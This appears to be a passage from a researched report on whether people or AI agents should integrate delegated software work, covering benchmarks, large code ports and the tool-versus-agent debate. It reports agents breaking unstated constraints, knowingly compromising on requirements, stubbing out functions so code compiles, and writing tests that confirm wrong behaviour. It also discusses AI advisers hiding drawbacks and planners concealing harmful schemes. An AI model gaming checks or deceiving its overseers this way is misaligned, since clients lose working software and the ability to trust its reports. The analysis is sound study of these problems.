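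The models differed widely in how often they asked questions. On one set of coding tasks, GPT-5.2 asked something in 81% of its attempts, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Pu and colleagues also varied what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the user. When told the user was sitting beside it and waiting to answer, it asked 266 questions over 300 attempts and raised its score for partial progress by 25.6 points. When told the user was a busy executive, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points, about two thirds of the benefit with fewer than half the questions. These models are about a year old, and newer ones may choose their questions better, but every question will take up some of the manager's time.

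Some gaps in a person's instructions leave no sign in the finished work. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took 48 tasks and made the goal, the background or the constraints (rules about what the agent may do, such as which records it may open) vague in some versions and absent in others. The researchers ran five models in four harnesses (the software that manages a model's tools and memory), for 20,160 runs in total. They scored completion (whether the agent finished the intended task) separately from compliance (whether it kept to the intended rules).

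With full instructions, agents completed 77% of the tasks and complied with the constraints 99% of the time. Unclear goals lowered completion by 57.2 points. Unclear constraints lowered completion by only 2.1 points, but lowered compliance by 73.0 points. When the instructions omitted the constraints, agents still completed 77.5% of the tasks, but none of the completed runs followed the constraints. The violations were visible in logs of the agents' actions.

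At the clinic, the manager might ask an agent to fill cancelled slots and forget to say that it must not read patients' medical notes to decide whom to text. The slots fill up and the diary looks right. Under end review, she would inspect only the diary, which doesn't show whether the agent read the notes.

The test is harsh because it holds agents to rules that nobody told them, and the researchers deliberately supplied tools that would break those rules. The agents also had only five minutes and got no reply if they asked a question. They seldom asked for clarification, doing so in about one run in ten in three of the harnesses and about one in four in the fourth. Huang and colleagues estimated that if every question had received a full answer, success would have risen by 24 points where the goal was missing, but by only 3 where the constraints were unclear. The researchers advise users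 to state permissions first.

Stating something vaguely can be worse than leaving it out. Pu and colleagues noticed that a phrase like "the file" often led agents to pick a file confidently, whereas a complete omission sometimes prompted a question. Huang and colleagues found that agents without answers to their questions did worse when the goal was missing than when it was vague. But when the estimated benefit of answers was included, agents did 5 points better with missing goals, because they had asked more useful questions about them.

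### Requirements that agents receive and still miss

Recovering a requirement doesn't guarantee that the agent will meet it. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes agents that think of a design that meets a stated requirement and then choose one that doesn't. The paper calls this specification satisficing, after Herbert Simon's word for accepting an option that seems good enough.

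In one task, a program had to repair the faulty fields of a record and leave the good ones alone. The agent first planned to do that, but then switched to a design that could overwrite good fields. It wrote in its reasoning that this was "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The finished code failed two of 69 tests.

Wang and Zhang found four kinds of excuse. The agent reinterprets the requirement, decides that some cases it covers will never arise, settles for a weaker version, or thinks the requirement conflicts with another one. For instance, an agent building the clinic's reminders could decide that patients will not cancel on the day of their appointment, and Ms Ito would then get her text.

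Across 113 programming tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna reported 90 such choices in 61 tasks, and DeepSeek V4 Flash reported 227 in 105. Simply telling GPT-5.6 Luna to check its plan for mistakes barely raised its pass rate, from 43.4% to 44.2%. An agent does not treat a compromise it has accepted as a mistake, so to get these reports, the researchers asked it to act as an adviser to the people who wrote the task and point out where it had departed from their wording. They then told it the wording would not change and had it reconsider each choice. Over four runs, this raised the average pass rate from 44.3% to 50.2%.

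These compromises are probably not the main reason agents fail. Without the extra step, GPT-5.6 Luna passed 47% of the tasks in which it later reported and reconsidered a compromise, and 41% of the others. For a person in charge of integration, the reports may matter more than the six points, because a list of where an agent knowingly compromised on a requirement would show decisions that a review at the end would miss.

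Examples can mislead an agent too. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build other agents from a written requirement and two example cases to practise on. They tested the finished agents on six new cases, including some that relied on parts of the requirement the examples did not illustrate. When builders started from nothing and reached a final score of at least 90 out of 100 on the examples, their agents averaged 9.9 on the new cases. If the clinic's manager conveys her taste through examples, an agent may assume they cover everything she wants.

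### Steering an agent a little at a time

The evidence so far suggests that agents complete fewer tasks when they receive instructions gradually, as they might from someone who discovers what they want as they go. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) turned 75 fully specified programming tasks into conversations in which a simulated user began with a vague request, inspected the agent's work, and added requirements one at a time. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 51% of the original tasks and 27% of the conversational ones. GPT-5.5 fell from 48% to 25%, and the average cost of each attempt rose from $2.78 to $9.84.

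The agents were not bad at inferring goals. The best models' first plans covered more than 80% of what the full instructions asked for, although Raghavendra and colleagues think the AI grader was generous to plans. Most of the trouble came afterwards. They had GPT-5.5 label the causes of failure in 287 unsuccessful attempts, with more than one label allowed for each:

- About a third of the labels were technical bugs, where the agent understood the requirement but wrote faulty code.
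- About a third were forgotten requirements, which the user had stated earlier and the agent never carried out.
- About 14% were misunderstandings or bad assumptions.
- About 12% were requirements that the simulated user never mentioned, which is a fault of the test.

The remaining labels were for new changes that broke something which had worked before.

The simulated user imitated demanding developers who criticise each version and keep adding details. Raghavendra and colleagues also tried a simpler user who explained the requirements when the agent asked. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each solved 29% of the tasks with this user, only 4 to 7 percentage points more than with the demanding one. Most of the fall in success rate therefore seems to come from having to learn the requirements through conversation at all, and less from how slowly the user reveals them.

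Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) found a similar effect in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* when the user also changes their mind. They rewrote ordinary test problems as conversations in which the user adds a detail, corrects an earlier one, or moves on to a related task. Each conversation ends at the original problem, so the original answer key still applies. After six changes, GPT-5.5's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 99% to 80.5%, and several models' accuracy kept falling as the number of changes rose. On programming tasks, GPT-5.2 fell from 80% to 62%, but the newer GPT-5.5 fell only from 86% to 80%, so this weakness may be shrinking.

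These results count against having the manager integrate the work by correcting one agent over weeks in one long conversation. The agent may fail on Thursday to apply what she said on Monday, and she has to notice. She could instead keep a written list of current requirements and start a fresh session for each feature. Each session would be short, but the agent building the reminders would have no information about the waiting list unless she thought to provide it.

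### How far simulated clients resemble people

The simulated clients in these experiments work from a complete account of what they want. When a real client had changed a requirement during a job, Li and colleagues used the final version, so the simulated client never changes its mind. They also left out design work that is hard to judge objectively, where people are most likely to say they will know it when they see it. Tack and colleagues' simulated users do change their minds, but only by following a script that leads to a goal fixed in advance. All these tests measure how well agents recover intent that exists and that someone could state if asked. Of the four kinds of tacit intent, they cover the obvious kind and leave the wordless, unformed and disputed kinds mostly untested.

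Real people also answer questions differently from simulated users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start, cooperated more, and complained less when things went wrong. Tests with simulated users should therefore make an agent's questions look more useful than they would be with a real client.

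The error can also make agents look worse than they are. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on online shopping tasks. Tests with simulated customers overestimated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. Replacing the model that played the customer changed an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points.

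Researchers keep using simulated clients because studies with people are expensive and do not scale, as *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) explains. Recordings of real work are a cheaper alternative. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 real coding sessions for moments when a developer objected to what the agent had done. Objections became less common over time, but a growing share of them were about violated constraints and inaccurate progress reports. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' finding that broken rules are harder to prevent than unfinished work. Developers can object only to what they notice, so the study probably missed some violations.

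### Goals that form during the work

*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) used recorded sessions to study requests that arise only during the work. An AI read each session and listed what the user wanted, how the user judged the results, and what prompted each request. For example, a user might ask for a change only after a test fails. A simulated user built from this list could respond to a different agent, and would make that request only if a test failed again.

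Kim, Wu and Kim compared five models on 58 sessions, 23 of which contained at least one request that depended on something happening during the session. GPT-6 Sol ranked first on the sessions without such requests and fourth on the sessions with them. A model's score on fully specified work may therefore be a poor guide to how well it serves someone whose goals are still developing. But the researchers chose sessions in which the user had objected to something, so sessions with such requests could be less common in everyday work.

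They also tested how closely simulated users match real ones. At each point in 89 sessions, a simulated user wrote the next reply, and an AI judge scored its similarity to the person's actual reply. Their own simulated user scored 53 out of 100. The kind used by Raghavendra and colleagues, which reveals a list one item at a time, scored 35. In 53% of the replayed sessions, the list-revealing user also asked for something earlier than the real person had. People evidently make many of their requests in reaction to what they have just seen, rather than working through a finished list.

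Even the better simulated user can ask only for what the person asked for in the recording. A different agent might have built something that gave the person a new idea, and the replay cannot show that. Sixteen developers watched replays of their own sessions and said 49% of the simulated replies sounded like them, 13% did not, and the rest were in between. The developers also had trouble predicting their own preferences. Before watching, they guessed how they would rank three agents, but after comparing the anonymous replays, 14 of the 16 changed their ranking and 10 changed their first choice.

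*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of writing and drawing, deals most directly with unformed goals. It argues that clarifying questions fail when the person has no answer yet. For example, someone who asks for an essay with "a unique tone" may be unable to say which tone until they read a very emotional draft and realise they want something personal and restrained.

The researchers built a simulated user whose wishes form a tree, from broad to specific. At first the user knows only the broad wishes, such as wanting a poem about an animal. The user discovers a more specific wish, such as wanting the animal to be a pet and then a cat, only when the model asks about it directly or produces something that matches it. A poem about a dog can still bring the user closer to realising that they want a cat. The researchers trained two small language models by rewarding them for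 each wish they helped the user discover.

The trained models uncovered about 10% more of these wishes than the best alternatives, in conversations about a third shorter. Instructing untrained models to help users discover their goals had mixed results. One model asked questions that the simulated users could not answer and did worse, while the other offered concrete options and did better. In a test with 75 people doing writing tasks, the trained model left them more satisfied and took less of their time.

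This is the best evidence so far that an agent can help with goals a person has not yet formed, and the person did not have to assemble anything. It weakens the quality argument for human integration, at least for a short piece of writing. But the simulated user has its whole tree of wishes from the start and only needs to discover them. Kim, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that real people may instead construct their wishes during the conversation, under the model's influence. Their simulated user also never abandons a wish it has found, while the manager might well abandon one after a week with her waiting list.

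None of these studies compared delegated and self-integrated work on broad, half-formed projects, which would test the quality reason directly. Such a test would be slow and expensive because each person would need to use the finished system for a while before judging it.

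## What has coding with AI agents shown about handing over the whole job?

Programmers have gone further than most people in handing whole jobs to agents, and in 2026 agents translated and reassembled several very large programs. These projects are good evidence for full delegation because people now rely on the finished software. In most of them, though, somebody had already built the same thing.

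### Half a million lines in 11 days

Bun is a toolkit for running and packaging JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so kept causing leaks and crashes. Another language, Rust, rejects many such errors before a program can run, but switching meant translating 535,496 lines of Zig. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that this would have taken three engineers about a year. In May 2026, AI agents did it in 11 days for about $165,000. Sumner is not a neutral source, because he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model he used, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

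The old program defined the goal, because the new one had to keep the same features, architecture and speed, with as few changes in behaviour as possible. Bun also had more than 60,000 tests, which made over a million checks. The tests were written in TypeScript rather than Zig, so they could run unchanged against the Rust version.

Sumner made the large decisions himself. He chose Rust, decided to translate everything at once instead of piece by piece, and asked for Rust that closely resembled the Zig so that his team could still maintain it. He then spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in the Zig should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. He tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448.

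For each file, one agent wrote the translation and two others looked for faults in it. These reviewers saw only the changes, not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. A fourth agent applied the corrections. At the busiest times, about 64 agents worked at once. None of the code worked when the translation was finished, and at one point the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. The agents fixed those, then cut the number of test files with failures from 972 to 23 in two days.

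Some of the trouble came from agents following instructions too literally. When Sumner asked them to get every part of the program to compile, they replaced functions that would not compile with empty stand-ins, so the code compiled but no longer did anything useful. Agents sharing a folder also ran commands that disturbed one another's unfinished work. Sumner responded by changing the instructions instead of repairing the code. For example, he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it.

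He merged the new version once every test passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that the tests were really running. Nobody could have read the million added lines closely in that time. He read much of the code alongside the original, and otherwise checked that the reviewing agents were catching discrepancies.

The tests still missed some faults. The port introduced 19 known regressions (faults that the old version did not have), all of which the team has fixed. In one, an agent left a temporary value of 64 where the old code had 2,048. This cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects exceeded the limit. Another printed a stray letter after package names, so "oxfmt" became "oxfmtr". A person could notice this at a glance, but no test had covered it. But the new version also fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig release.

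Agents did most of the assembly in the Bun port, including working out where to move code when parts of the program turned out to depend on one another in circles. But people did not hand over the whole job. They had spent five years choosing Bun's features and settling how those features should interact, and Sumner supervised the port throughout and decided when to accept the result. The port shows that agents can carry out an integration when people have already answered most of its hard questions, but it is much weaker evidence that agents can answer those questions themselves.

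### GitHub's slower route

GitHub kept people closer to the work when it used agents to rewrite its Copilot runtime, the software that runs its coding agent. The project moved the runtime from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Stephen Toub, the engineer who drove it, published the main account, *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026). *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the rewrite took about three and a half months, $120,000 in AI costs and roughly three weeks of Toub's time. Toub estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

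The work went in as 128 pull requests, or proposed changes that other people can review. Each replaced one component while the rest of the program kept running, and GitHub shipped 135 releases during the work. Downie (2026) reports in *Making the migration affordable* that the existing whole-system tests ran against the new code throughout. For one component, 15 agent sessions worked on separate branches, or copies of the code, which somebody then had to combine.

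GitHub promoted the project as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, says this is true only in a narrow sense, because teammates connected the runtime to other software and reviewed the changes. Even so, no human read all 800,000 lines of code.

GitHub replaced one component at a time, so it could have stopped at 128 points with a working product. Julien Danjou, a programmer who moved a much smaller tool to Rust one command at a time, objects to large single merges. He argues that nobody can review a million lines at once, so accepting them is "merging hope". Sumner considered the gradual route for Bun but rejected it because it requires temporary code to connect the old and new halves. His result suggests that a single large merge can work with enough tests, although the 19 regressions give Danjou's objection some support.

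### The old program as a check

An executable check is a test that a computer can run to decide whether a result is acceptable. An existing program provides an unusually good one. If P is the old program and Q the new one, the check is whether

Q(x) = P(x)

for every test input x. The agent does not need to know what anyone wants, because P has already settled every choice, including choices its programmers never noticed making.

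The developer who led the port of part of the Ladybird web browser applied this check strictly, requiring byte-for-byte identical output from the old and new versions (quoted in Willison, 2026). Agents translated about 25,000 lines in two weeks with no regressions. The developer still decided what to port and in what order, and steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts. In *Grit*, Scott Chacon describes a bolder project, in which agents rewrote the version-control program Git as a library that other software can use. Git's own tests were the check, and by his account the new version passes all of them.

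Tests help agents remove only the mistakes that the tests can detect. Suppose a translation begins with 1,000 mistakes, of which the tests can detect 980. If agents repair half of the remaining detectable mistakes in each round, fewer than one will be left after ten rounds. The other 20 will remain, however many more rounds the agents run. Engineer's Codex notes that agents miss hidden behaviour in the old system.

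A port that matches an old program also keeps its faults. Bun's port carried over an error from the Zig code that had gone unnoticed until the lower limit on file names exposed it. If the clinic already had an appointment system that sent reminders for cancelled appointments, agents could probably translate it faithfully, and the new system would still remind Ms Ito of the appointment she had cancelled.

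### When nothing exists to copy

New products lack this kind of check. Engineer's Codex gives the examples of how an interface should feel and whether a function needs to exist. Teams often settle these questions by trial and error.

Agents can write all the code for a new product. OpenAI's *Harness Engineering* (2026) describes a team that began with an empty repository in August 2025 and had agents write about a million lines of code in five months. The team, which grew from three engineers to seven, wrote no code by hand and estimated that the work took a tenth of the usual time. But the engineers specified what they wanted and built tools that let the agents test their work. The case doesn't show how much of the deciding people can hand over.

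The software engineer Lalit Maganti described using AI agents to build syntaqlite, a set of developer tools for the SQLite database, in *Eight years of wanting, three months of building with AI* (April 2026). The agents did well on implementation, including the tedious work of covering SQLite's many grammar rules. On architecture, they led Maganti into weeks of dead ends, with designs that felt productive at first and then failed. Because agents made it easy to reorganise code, Maganti also kept putting off design decisions, and the increasingly confused code made those decisions harder to think about.

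Maganti's explanation is that implementation has an answer that can be checked, at least locally, because the code either compiles and passes its tests or doesn't, while design has no such answer. Agents were also least useful where Maganti's goals were still unclear. Maganti had wanted the tools for eight years but still had no design for them.

Maganti discarded the first version and built a second, making more of the design decisions personally. This is one of the few cases in which the same person tried both ways on the same project, and it favours human integration. The comparison is weak, though, because Maganti knew far more when starting the second version, having learned what the design should be partly through weeks of dead ends on the first. As Berry and Wing suggested about prototypes, a second attempt also tends to go better whatever the method.

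### Feedback decides what agents do well

In *What's Easy Now?*, Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, offers a general explanation for this pattern. He predicts that in the long run a task will be easy for agents if it gives them accurate feedback and hard if it does not, however difficult it looks to people.

The argument starts from an electronic circuit that calculates a square root using an amplifier and a multiplier, neither of which can do so alone. The multiplier squares the circuit's output and feeds the result back to the amplifier, which adjusts the output until its square matches the input. A coding agent puts a language model in a similar loop. The model writes code, runs it, reads the errors and tries again, and so produces work it could not have produced in one attempt.

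Brooker expects system software, on the scale of a program that stores a database's records on disk, to become easier for AI agents to build than a website. On a single attempt, the website is probably easier, as most people would expect. But a computer can test the storage software against a short list of rules about what it must and must never do. A website has to be easy for people to use, and only people can give that feedback, which they do slowly and inconsistently. Architecture is like the website in this respect, because people tend to judge it by knowing it when they see it.

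If this is right, tacit intent is a problem for agents mainly because it makes feedback slow. An agent can run an automatic test hundreds of times a day, but the clinic's manager may need a week to judge one version of her waiting list. Better models would need fewer versions, which would reduce the problem but not remove it.

She could give that feedback without assembling anything herself. Brooker proposes writing down what a good result looks like and building tools that check for it, which works better for storage software than for goals that are still unformed.

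Agents can write the missing tests, but the same guess may end up in both the code and the test. An agent that wrongly assumes the clinic never charges a late fee will write a test confirming that nobody was charged. This worry came up in one of the larger trials on real software. In May 2025, Microsoft began using a coding agent on the multimillion-line core of .NET, its platform for building programs. According to a summary by daily.dev, the agent submitted 878 pull requests in ten months, and the team merged 535. Nearly two thirds of the lines the agent added were tests, and some of those tests risked treating incorrect behaviour as correct.

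The agent did well on clearly bounded, mechanical tasks and struggled with architectural judgement, as Brooker would expect. It succeeded most often at cleaning up and removing code (84.7%) and least often at performance work (54.5%). The performance result fits Brooker's view less neatly, because computers can measure speed. But Brooker's claim about performance covers only cases with good benchmarks, and the agent may not have had access to the ones it needed. Written instructions on how to build and test the project raised the success rate from 41.7% to about 71%, so people can supply much of what an agent lacks by writing it down.

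### What developers keep for themselves

*Why AI Agents Still Need You*, a field study from June 2025, observed 19 developers using an agent to resolve 33 open issues, such as bugs and feature requests, in projects to which they had already contributed. The developers chose how to divide the work with the agent, and they resolved about half of the issues. Those who worked through an issue in steps, checking and redirecting the agent, succeeded more often than those who handed over the whole issue at once.

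The study traced part of the difficulty to tacit knowledge. Developers knew things about their projects that the issue did not mention, and they had to notice what was missing before they could tell the agent. This was easier when they worked in steps, because each piece of work gave them something to react to. But the developers chose their own methods, so those who worked in steps may have been more skilled or had easier issues. The study also used agents from mid-2025, which were far weaker than current ones.

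*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) observed 13 experienced developers and surveyed 99. The developers liked using agents but kept control of the design, relying on their own expertise to direct and check the agents' work. The study describes what professionals prefer and believe to be good practice, but it does not establish that their software would have been worse without that control.

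*SWE-chat* (April 2026) covers about 6,000 recorded sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents. In 41% of sessions, agents wrote virtually all the code that the developer kept, and in 23% the developer wrote all of it. Many developers had thus stopped writing code but still directed the agents. Users corrected the agent, reported a failure or interrupted it in 44% of their turns. Only 44% of the code that agents produced ended up in the saved version of the project.

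Some of that pushback concerned errors, which better models will make less often. Some presumably came from people who saw a result and realised they wanted something else, as in the replayed sessions that Kim, Wu and Kim studied. Counting objections doesn't distinguish between the two. The count also comes from developers who share their work publicly, and it would include few objections from people who delegate completely and never check the result.

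### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned integration to a person on some projects and to an agent on others. The case for either arrangement therefore rests on projects that differ in many other ways. Bun had a million automatic checks, a new and powerful model, and a budget of $165,000. Maganti had earlier models and no existing design. Nobody can tell from these two cases how much of the difference in outcome came from the person's role.

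METR has shown that randomised trials with working programmers are possible. In early 2025 it randomly decided whether 16 experienced developers could use AI on each of 246 tasks from their own projects. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although they had expected it to save time. That slowdown is a poor guide to the present because the tools were much weaker than today's, and the trial varied access to AI rather than who put the work together. A similar trial could give every developer the same agent and vary only whether the developer or the agent chooses and connects the parts. The researchers would have to judge the results by asking the people who wanted the software, some weeks after they began to use it.

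### How quickly agents are improving at whole jobs

Some recent benchmarks come closer to this kind of judgement than automatic tests do. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition released in October 2026, grades an agent's changes to a project by whether the project's maintainer would merge them. A maintainer may refuse working code, for instance because it does not fit the rest of the project. In Anthropic's comparison of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 49.1%, which means it fell short of this standard about half the time on individual changes rather than whole systems.

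The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on complete jobs. It began with 240 projects that freelancers had done for pay, in fields such as architecture, video and game design. An agent receives the original brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the freelancer's. At first, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%.

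Much of the case for human integration rested on agents doing poor work, and a rise from one project in 40 to two in five within 13 months badly weakens that part of it. Many of these projects involve taste and presentation, which executable checks cover badly, so the rise also counts against a simple reading of Brooker's argument. Models have evidently learned a good deal about what clients in general like, without the particular client there to tell them.

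We learn less from the index about what only the client could supply. The freelancer competing with the agent also worked from the brief, so the score compares one form of delegation with another. The index excludes projects that depend on continual discussion with the client, and its evaluators never had to rely on the work. Yet people have long paid freelancers on these terms and tolerated results that missed what the brief left out. The clinic's manager might do the same if an agent could deliver by tomorrow what would take a good software firm six months.

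## What do the tool AI and agent AI arguments say about who should integrate?

Writers on AI safety were debating tool AI and agent AI years before any agent could build a clinic's software. Most worried that a powerful AI might pursue a goal nobody wanted, and few asked who should integrate the pieces of a job. Their proposals are still relevant to that question because each one divides the choosing, connecting and accepting between people and machines.

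### An AI that reports instead of acting

Holden Karnofsky made the best-known case for tool AI in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), when he was helping to run the charity evaluator GiveWell. The Singularity Institute wanted to work out how to give very powerful AI agents safe goals. Karnofsky declined to recommend it, partly because he thought it had ignored a safer design, tool AI.

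Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as programs that share their first step. Both calculate which action would do most to raise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. A tool then describes the action to the user, along with its likely effects and some alternatives, while an agent carries it out. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always write the first step without the agent's second. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. If he doesn't like the route, "for whatever reason", he can change the settings and look at another.

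That phrase allows for tacit intent. A driver may hate a roundabout without having thought of avoiding it as a requirement, and she only has to notice it on the map to object to the route. *Tools versus agents* gives a starker example, in which somebody asks an AI to "prevent human suffering" and it comes up with two plans, one to kill everybody and the other to cure all diseases and make people young and immortal. The request does not rule out the first plan, but anyone would reject it on sight.

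Karnofsky distrusted agents because complex plans usually fail without feedback along the way. He put the chance that an all-powerful agent would cause disaster above 90%, even if 100 of the world's most qualified people had checked its goals. With a tool, the user gives feedback before anything happens.

However, Google Maps joins the roads together, and the driver accepts or rejects the result. Karnofsky's proposal therefore resembles end review more than human integration, except that she can compare several finished routes and chooses before driving any of them. The proposal supports having people do the accepting, but it does not settle who should do the other three acts of integration.

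### Plans that nobody can check

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the institute's founders, replied that "just make suggestions" is much easier to say than to program. The tool has to work out what the user wants, predict the consequences of actions, search through more plans than it could examine one by one, and explain the one it picks. A mistake in any of these steps could produce a dangerous plan, which would still be dangerous if a person carried it out.

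Yudkowsky thought explanation was a particular problem for tool AI. A chess computer can tell a player to move a pawn, but its full reason for the move is a tree of billions of positions. An AI might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and nobody could confirm by reading the sequence that the protein would fold as predicted. Programming the tool to make people understand its predictions creates another problem, which he illustrated with a reader's example. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI tells the patient that death is certain and near, predicting that the patient will then commit suicide, which would end the disease at no cost.

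The clinic's manager is in a better position than the patient, because she can judge much of her system by using it. She can see that Ms Ito got a reminder for a cancelled appointment without understanding how the software orders its queue. Yudkowsky's objection is most serious when trying out the plan is dangerous, or when the harm would appear late or out of sight.

Dividing the plan into parts gives her limited protection. A planner that designed all eight features could spread a harmful scheme across them so that each looked ordinary, and she would then assemble it herself. Having independent systems design the features would help, because they would have to coordinate to hide a scheme this way.

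Yudkowsky also pointed out that most software acts without asking. A car adjusts its fuel mix without consulting the driver because her advice wouldn't be worth the trouble of asking. He admitted he had made little progress in saying precisely what people gain by approving an AI's suggestions. Part of the answer is that approving or rejecting a suggestion reveals something about what a person wants that she might not have been able to say beforehand. But this mainly improves the quality of the result, and she could still approve a charming booking page whose code leaks patient records.

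### People as the slow step

Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that people will abandon tool AIs even if they are safer. The first reason is economic and rests on Amdahl's law, which describes how much faster a process becomes when only part of it speeds up. If a person causes half the delay in a trading firm's decisions, speeding up everything else can at most double the firm's speed.

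Suppose the clinic's system once took 180 hours to program and 20 hours for the manager to integrate. Removing the integration work would have saved a tenth of the time. If AI cuts the programming to 2 hours, the job takes 22 hours, and removing the manager would make it 11 times as fast. As AI gets better at producing parts, removing her would save a larger share of the total time.

Gwern's closest example to human integration is advanced chess, in which people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Then, for a few years, players did well by choosing among moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, the people choosing had become a liability, and their mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, decided many games. People now mostly prepare openings.

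But chess players agree on what counts as winning, so a computer can measure whether the person's choices help. There is no such agreed standard for deciding whether the clinic should charge Ms Ito. The chess example applies well to choices about means, such as how to store the diary, where the manager's opinion could only make things worse, but badly to choices where her opinion is part of what makes an answer right.

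Speed also matters less for some jobs than for others. A trading firm makes thousands of decisions a day and loses money if a rival is faster. The clinic chooses its late-fee rule once and revises it occasionally, so saving the manager's 20 hours would be convenient but would have little effect on whether the clinic survived.

Gwern has mostly been right about what people would choose. For some years after they appeared, language models had broad abilities but did little on their own, which fit Karnofsky's picture fairly well. Programmers have since had agents translate entire large programs, including most of the work of putting the parts together, because it saved months. They have been slower to hand over design decisions, and the developers recorded in *SWE-chat* still corrected their agents often.

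### Choosing actions makes a system more capable

Gwern's second reason, which is less familiar and probably more important, is that a system that chooses its own actions also becomes better at answering questions. It can decide which parts of the input to examine, how long to think, what data to learn from and which experiment to run next. One example is DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which reached professional level by learning to predict human moves and became superhuman only after playing against itself and exploring positions that no person had recorded.

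Another argument is that an agent can always choose to only report, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. Gwern adds the condition that the agent has enough experience to learn when acting does not help.

Evidence from current agents strongly supports the claim about capability. In the freelance jobs that Li and colleagues studied, agents did far better when they could choose what to ask. Coding agents also depend on running their programs and reading the errors, as Brooker's account of feedback would predict.

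But an AI does not need power over the real clinic to ask questions or run tests on a copy of the software. It can choose what to read and which tests to run while the manager still decides what the system contains and when patients start using it. People could therefore get much of the gain Gwern describes while keeping the integration step themselves.

If the manager hands out features one at a time and joins them herself, she cuts each builder off from the most useful feedback. For example, an AI that builds the reminders without seeing the waiting list cannot find out by experiment how the two clash. She could let an agent assemble trial versions and show her where the features conflict, but then the agent would be doing much of the integration.

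The logical argument is weaker in practice because current agents are poor at knowing when to stop and report. The agents Huang and colleagues tested, for example, seldom asked for clarification. The argument also assumes that a higher score means a better result. If the score leaves out something the manager cares about, an agent that is better at raising the score may serve her worse.

Gwern even treats goals that people can't put into words as a reason to give AI more agency. If people can recognize a good result but can't describe it in advance, programmers can't write down a simple measure of error to train on. They have to use reinforcement learning, letting the system try things and rewarding the results people like. This works for short texts that people can judge by the thousand. The manager can't judge a thousand versions of her clinic's software, but the method doesn't require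 her to build any of them.

### Many services instead of one agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes the fullest alternative to a single powerful agent, a model called Comprehensive AI Services. In this model, developers build many services that each do a bounded task with limited resources. A translation service, for example, might use broad knowledge of the world but still only return translations. Together, the services could eventually do anything people can do, including developing new services.

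Drexler gave the example of an engineering design produced with several AI services. One service discusses the job with the client in words and sketches. Another turns that informal description into a technical specification and helps revise it. A third generates designs, simulates them and scores them against the client's objectives, including tacit constraints. The services can also use models that predict what people would approve of, so that nobody has to list every obvious requirement. Drexler considered finding out what people want to be part of the design work.

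He answered the worry that people decide too slowly by separating tactical decisions from strategic ones. An AI should control a defensive missile, because a person would react too late. Strategic decisions leave more time, and an AI that can make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options. At the clinic, the software would automatically offer each free slot to a patient, and the manager would choose the rules it follows.

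This division helps less with the many decisions that are neither urgent nor strategic. A system may contain 200 small choices that matter to the manager, and reviewing a menu of options for each would take up much of her week. She would also have to know which choices needed a menu.

The menus can also leave out the option the manager would prefer. Drexler suggested choosing options by the Pareto criterion, which drops an option only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in one. Suppose two waiting lists cost the same, but one fills 95% of cancelled slots and the other fills 90%. An AI that compares only cost and filled slots will drop the second. But if the second list has receptionists telephone elderly patients, the manager might have preferred it as soon as she saw it. The AI can apply the criterion only to the respects it has been given, and those omit her tacit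 intent.

Drexler also considered whether an AI adviser would manipulate the person it advises. Suppose a design is worth 10 points to the clinic. An honest description gives it a 50% chance of acceptance, while one that hides a drawback gives it 90%. If developers train the adviser by rewarding it for results, the honest description earns 5 points on average and the misleading one earns 9. Drexler proposed scoring the adviser on how well the design would work if the manager accepted it. Both descriptions then score 10, so hiding the drawback doesn't raise the adviser's score.

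Human integration creates the same incentive, because a person chooses among AI-made parts. If a company trains its model on which drafts people accept, the model will learn to produce drafts that look acceptable. Drexler expected competition to push models in this direction, just as it already favors news stories that attract attention whether or not they are true.

### Who combines the services?

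In Drexler's scheme, AI services do most of the integrating. He treated coordinating the other services as one more service, and left people to choose among strategies and oversee the results. The main objection to his model is about that coordinating role.

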